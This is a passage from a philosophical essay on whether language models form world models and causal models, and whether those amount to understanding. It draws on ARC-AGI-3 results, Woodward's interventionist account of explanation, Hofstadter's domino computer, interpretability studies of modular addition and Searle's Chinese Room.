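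Marcus's examples show that a model can state a rule and still break it, so a correct explanation is poor evidence that the model will follow the rule. The examples don't support his stronger claim that language models never form a proper world model of anything. A player who loses track of one piece may still know where most of the others are. Most conceivable moves in an unfamiliar chess position are illegal, so a system with no information about the board would rarely find a legal one.

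Marcus also points out that nobody can find a database inside a language model that stores everything about one person and can be updated, but nobody can find one in a brain either. The definition Millière and Buckner use requires only that internal states mirror the structure of something and that the system's success depends on this. Marcus accepts that the Othello research found a solid case, but he knew of no other. The experiment that replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku provides at least a little evidence from a general language model, although it concerned one fixed fact rather than a changing board.

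The disagreement is therefore partly about what "world model" means. In a note to the essay, Marcus discusses research from Google DeepMind that defines a world model as a way of predicting the next state from the current state and an action. He wants something closer to a physics engine, which represents particular objects and their properties. A system could predict the effects of its actions well without representing objects that way, and would still have a causal model in the sense that matters for the ball.

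### Finding out the rules by acting

If language models only imitate, as Marcus believes, they should fail at games that nobody has written about and whose rules the player has to discover. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of such games. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as success. People can solve all of the games.

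The prediction looked right when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%, according to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised in April. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

On the same day, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra. Both scores are for the same model, and the difference comes from the harness, not from improvement over time. A harness is the software that passes the model each new screen of the game and carries out its moves. The foundation uses the 62.7% for comparisons because the standard harness treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% comes from a harness that let Astra use context-management features designed by OpenAI, which determine how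 much of a long history remains available to the model and in what form.

This success is harder to explain as recitation than a right answer about a ball is. An action in a game is an intervention, and the player has to use the new information it produces to choose further actions. Lampinen and colleagues had shown that a system trained only on records of someone else's experiments could learn to experiment for itself, and Astra's score suggests that a general model can now do something similar in many unfamiliar games. By Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent that reliably reached a wide enough range of goals in such a game would have to encode the effects of its actions. A high score doesn't show that an agent can reach that range, because each game sets only certain goals.

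The score also doesn't show where the knowledge is. If a model keeps notes on what each action does, the causal model may be partly in the notes, and the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that the score depends heavily on how the history is handled. The model's weights stay the same during a game, so what it discovers is lost unless something stores it. Companies have also known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games, which would teach useful ways to explore without teaching the rules of any hidden game.

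Small artificial games are also much more controlled than kicking a ball in a park. An action has a clear result, the player can often try it again, and wind or mud need not interfere. In a test closer to kicking a real ball, a model could kick simulated balls in a world with unfamiliar physics, where heavy balls might roll further than light ones, and then predict the result of a kick it hadn't tried.

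## Whether a causal model is enough for understanding

A language model that correctly predicted the effects of untried kicks in such a simulated world would have a causal model of the balls. Whether it would also understand why they roll depends on what understanding is.

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation supports the view that a causal model is enough for understanding. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he argues that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, and so lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. He thinks this is both necessary and sufficient for an explanation. "The hand let go" explains why the ball fell because the ball would have stayed put if the hand had kept its grip. A good explanation also shows what makes no difference, such as the ball's colour. Woodward writes about explanation, but philosophers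 often regard understanding as the goal of explanation. On that view, someone understands why the ball fell if they can answer such what-if questions. A physics textbook contains the answers but can't apply them to a new case, so understanding takes an ability as well as information.

A barometer's fall doesn't explain the storm that follows, because low air pressure causes both, just as wind could move both the flag and the ball in the park. To rule out such cases, Woodward considers only what-if questions about changes made by interventions. An intervention has to affect the outcome only through the supposed cause, and it can't be correlated with the outcome's other causes. Knocking someone's arm so that they drop a ball is not a clean intervention on their grip, because the knock also pushes the ball.

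Some explanations are deeper than others. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) compares Galileo's law of falling bodies with Newton's laws.

Galileo: h = 4.9t²

Newton: h = (GM / 2r²) × t²

Here h is the height in metres, t the time in seconds, and M and r the planet's mass and radius. Galileo's law and Newton's laws both predict that a ball on Earth takes about 2 seconds to fall 20 metres. Galileo's law also works for other heights, but it gives the wrong time for Mars, where the fall takes about 3.3 seconds. Newton's laws give the right time for Mars, and also for an Earth with twice the mass and the same radius, where the fall would take about 1.4 seconds. They are deeper because they let one vary the planet's mass and radius, which Galileo's law treats as fixed.

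A formula can also be right at a few points without explaining anything. If we round 4.9 to 5, the following odd law gives the correct time for drops from 5, 20 and 45 metres:

h + (h − 5)(h − 20)(h − 45) = 5t²

For a drop from 21 metres, the left side of the equation is −363, so no fall time satisfies it. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that such a law explains even the drops it gets right, because it fails when the height changes slightly. By the same reasoning, a language model that had memorised falls from a few common heights would not be able to explain those falls either.

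On Woodward's account, a device that stores a ball's height and speed understands the ball's motion roughly as well as Galileo did. Yet it is hard to believe that two numbers and a rule for updating them understand anything. A defender could reply that the device has a tiny amount of understanding, or that understanding requires many causal models working together. The second reply seems better, but it adds a requirement that Woodward's account doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues test for something like this requirement when they ask language models to follow one change through several steps.

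### The domino that never falls

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system could track everything that happens and still not understand it. In their view, understanding does not consist in having a world model, by which they mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

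Their first case is a computer made of dominoes, which Douglas Hofstadter imagined in 2007. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel along the rows, split, join and go round in loops. The computer tests whether a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. Loops of dominoes then test possible divisors. If one divides the number, dominoes fall along a "divisor stretch"; otherwise they fall along a "prime stretch".

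When the input is 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. Someone who tracks every domino can explain why any one of them stays up by saying that its neighbours didn't fall either. Gupta and Pruthi object that this only raises the same question about the neighbours. In their view, the domino stays up because 641 is prime.

A model that tracked only dominoes would answer Woodward's questions correctly. If someone added a 642nd domino to the input row, the model could predict a signal in the divisor stretch by following thousands of falls. A person who knew about primes could predict the same thing at once, because 642 is even. That person would also know that no correctly built machine, whatever its parts, would find a divisor of 641.

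The person's explanation seems better, but Woodward's account has trouble explaining why. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) points out that the account readily allows for high-level causes, but that its early versions apparently can't show that these ever explain better than fine-grained ones. Hitchcock and Woodward even call generality about other systems "the wrong sort of generality" for measuring how deep an explanation is. So the domino example is as much a problem for Woodward's account as for world models.

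### Proofs and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi's second case is mathematical proof. To prove that no list of primes is complete, Euclid multiplied the primes on the list and added 1. For 2, 3 and 5 this gives 31, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so some prime must be missing from the list. A reader could check every step without seeing why anyone would add 1. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people don't feel they have understood a proof until they know why its steps come in that order.

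Answering what-if questions can provide some of this understanding. Without the added 1 in Euclid's proof, the number would be 30, which every prime on the list divides, and the proof would fail. This explains why the step is needed, but not how Euclid thought of it.

The third case is the physicist Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits. Heated elements give off light at a few sharp frequencies, but the physics of the time predicted a continuous range. In Bohr's theory, an atom gives off light when an electron jumps to an inner orbit, and the frequency depends on the difference in energy between the two orbits, so only certain frequencies are possible. Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that someone who learned the theory without knowing about the sharp frequencies would not understand it as the solution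 to a problem.

This case combines a fact about atoms, that the sharp lines depend on the fixed orbits, with a fact about the history of physics, that Bohr was trying to explain those lines. A causal model that included light could represent the first fact. People can understand why a ball falls without knowing what problem Newton was working on, and a chatbot could easily have learned from textbooks what Bohr was trying to explain even if it couldn't predict what an atom would do. Knowing the history therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding atoms.

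### Adding primes to the world model

Defenders of world models could reply that a world model can include abstract facts, such as that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a world model can include anything, its defenders can adjust it to fit every counterexample, and no evidence could refute them. Gupta and Pruthi also think the proposal is circular, because it explains understanding by putting understanding into the model's states.

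The first objection works against someone who keeps adding states to save the general claim that understanding is having a world model. It is weaker against a claim about a particular network. Suppose a network predicts whether the divisor stretch will fall, and researchers claim beforehand that it represents whether the input is prime. They could train a probe on some numbers and test it on others. They could also edit the activations from "prime" to "not prime" and check whether the network then predicts a fall. The claim could fail either test.

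Gupta and Pruthi also accept that researchers track the squares of a game board and not the grain of its wood, so some abstraction is normal. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which isn't a physical property of the disc. It is hard to see why this abstraction should be allowed if primality isn't.

The charge of circularity does not account for the difference between knowing a fact and knowing what depends on it. Someone could know that 641 is prime without seeing what that has to do with dominoes. They would not know that the domino would have fallen if 641 had not been prime, and a causal model can represent such connections. Gupta and Pruthi are right, though, that this leaves open why the model should include primality in particular. One possible answer is that a single principle can replace a very large number of separate facts.

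### Three kinds of understanding

That answer is close to the view of Beckmann and Queloz, who take understanding to be a grasp of connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what is being connected. The ball examples are not theirs.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example with a ball | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different presentations of one thing | "Ball", its French translation and a photograph | One pattern of activations responds to all of them, responds most strongly only to them, and affects the output |
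| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | The ball was in the hand and is now in the air | The activations carry the right facts, keep up with changes, and affect the output |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | Falls of different objects on Earth and on the Moon | A compact mechanism gives the right answers, including in new cases |

The evidence cited for conceptual understanding includes a pattern that responds to eyes. It becomes active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in a text smiley, and for code that draws eyes. State-of-the-world understanding can concern fixed facts, such as Marie Curie's work as a physicist, or changing ones, such as the positions of the discs on an Othello board.

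Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers on a loop from 0 to 112. On this loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because counting to 126 passes 112 and starts again at 0. Early in training, the network got its training sums right but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it became nearly perfect on new sums too. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, which made it harder for the network to keep memorised sums.

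The researchers examined the weights and switched off parts of the network, and found that it treated each number as an angle. The number a corresponds to a turn of 360 × a / 113 degrees, so 55 and 71 are turns of about 175 and 226 degrees. Together they make one full turn plus about 41 degrees, which is the angle for 13. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this total. The cosine is 1 for the right answer but nearly 1 for the neighbouring numbers too, so the network uses five circles that turn at different speeds and combines their scores. Two circles, one turning 20 times as fast as the other, are enough to show how this works.

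| Possible answer | Score on the slow circle | Score on the fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

This is good evidence that training can replace a list of facts with a rule. But the rule is about arithmetic, and nobody can intervene to change what 55 + 71 equals. So a network can have principled understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense without a causal model of anything.

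A network can also have one kind of understanding without another. Early in training, the adding network had facts without the principle. It had learned the principle by the end, but it had no changing situation to track. Othello-GPT tracks a changing board, but apparently with many small rules. A model could recognise balls in any language and still connect them with false claims.

Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which means finding a new principle while working on a problem. They thought language models were weak at fluid understanding. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this has changed, at least for small games.

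A large language model is likely to use several such mechanisms at once, alongside much shallower ones. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude used a mechanism that put the sum near 92 and others that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. Studies of logical arguments found a mechanism that followed an argument's form correctly, but others that responded to its content could override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits.

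Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even a model's broad success doesn't show whether it relies on principles or on a mass of shortcuts. They think people deserve more trust than models because people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot. This may be too generous to people, since participants in Studdiford and Lupyan's study often repeated their mistakes when asked again.

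### Understanding and consciousness

None of these tests measures whether the model experiences anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system's states can represent the world without the system having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. They think such states may be a crucial step toward understanding but are probably not enough for it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) considers what we gain by showing that a model's states refer to things, if this isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that a state about a ball can be wrong about the ball, and a system must be capable of such errors to understand balls.

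Searle set a higher standard for understanding in his Chinese Room argument of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the replies, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. By 2010 he was saying the argument showed that a program isn't enough "for consciousness or intentionality". Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* calls this a significant change that he apparently didn't notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* says that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support the shift, and that the shift reflects the close connection between understanding and consciousness in Searle's later work.

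That later work includes Searle's Connection Principle, which Block summarises in *Consciousness and accessibility* as the claim that unconscious mental states must be accessible to consciousness in principle. If so, a chatbot's internal state about a falling ball isn't a mental state unless it could become conscious, however many what-if questions it helps the chatbot answer.

According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Dennett and Søgaard deny that understanding requires awareness of it, because there are documented cases of unconscious understanding. For example, a fielder who runs to where a ball will land may be unable to say how they knew where to go. Searle could reply that the fielder is conscious and might become aware of what they were doing. But nobody can become aware of every step the brain takes to work out where to run, and those steps seem to be part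 of the fielder's grasp of how balls move.

Even if a chatbot were conscious, its words might not mean anything to it. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, describes a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but only someone who can read hieroglyphs finds meaning in the result. Krzanowski thinks the copier lacks a commitment to what the signs mean. To have such a commitment, a system needs beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself, and it has to respond to reasons and to its own errors.

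The example shows that a conscious person can produce symbols without understanding them. It doesn't show that a system could understand anything without being conscious, and Krzanowski doesn't claim it does. The copier is also a poor comparison for a chatbot, because the copier couldn't answer a question written in hieroglyphs.

Krzanowski also argues that a model can't get meaning from its training text, because a model trained on grammatical but meaningless text would be just as fluent. But that text would have to differ from ordinary training text, as it would with English*, the language that Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagined. A model trained on sentences unrelated to the world might write fluently, but it would have no basis for answering questions about balls correctly.

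Researchers can partly test whether a model responds to its own errors. If a chatbot has said that a ball fell and broke a glass, they could tell it that the ball was on a shelf all along. It should then withdraw the claim that the ball fell and reconsider what broke the glass. Krzanowski could still deny that the chatbot was committed to either answer, and he doesn't describe a test that would settle this.
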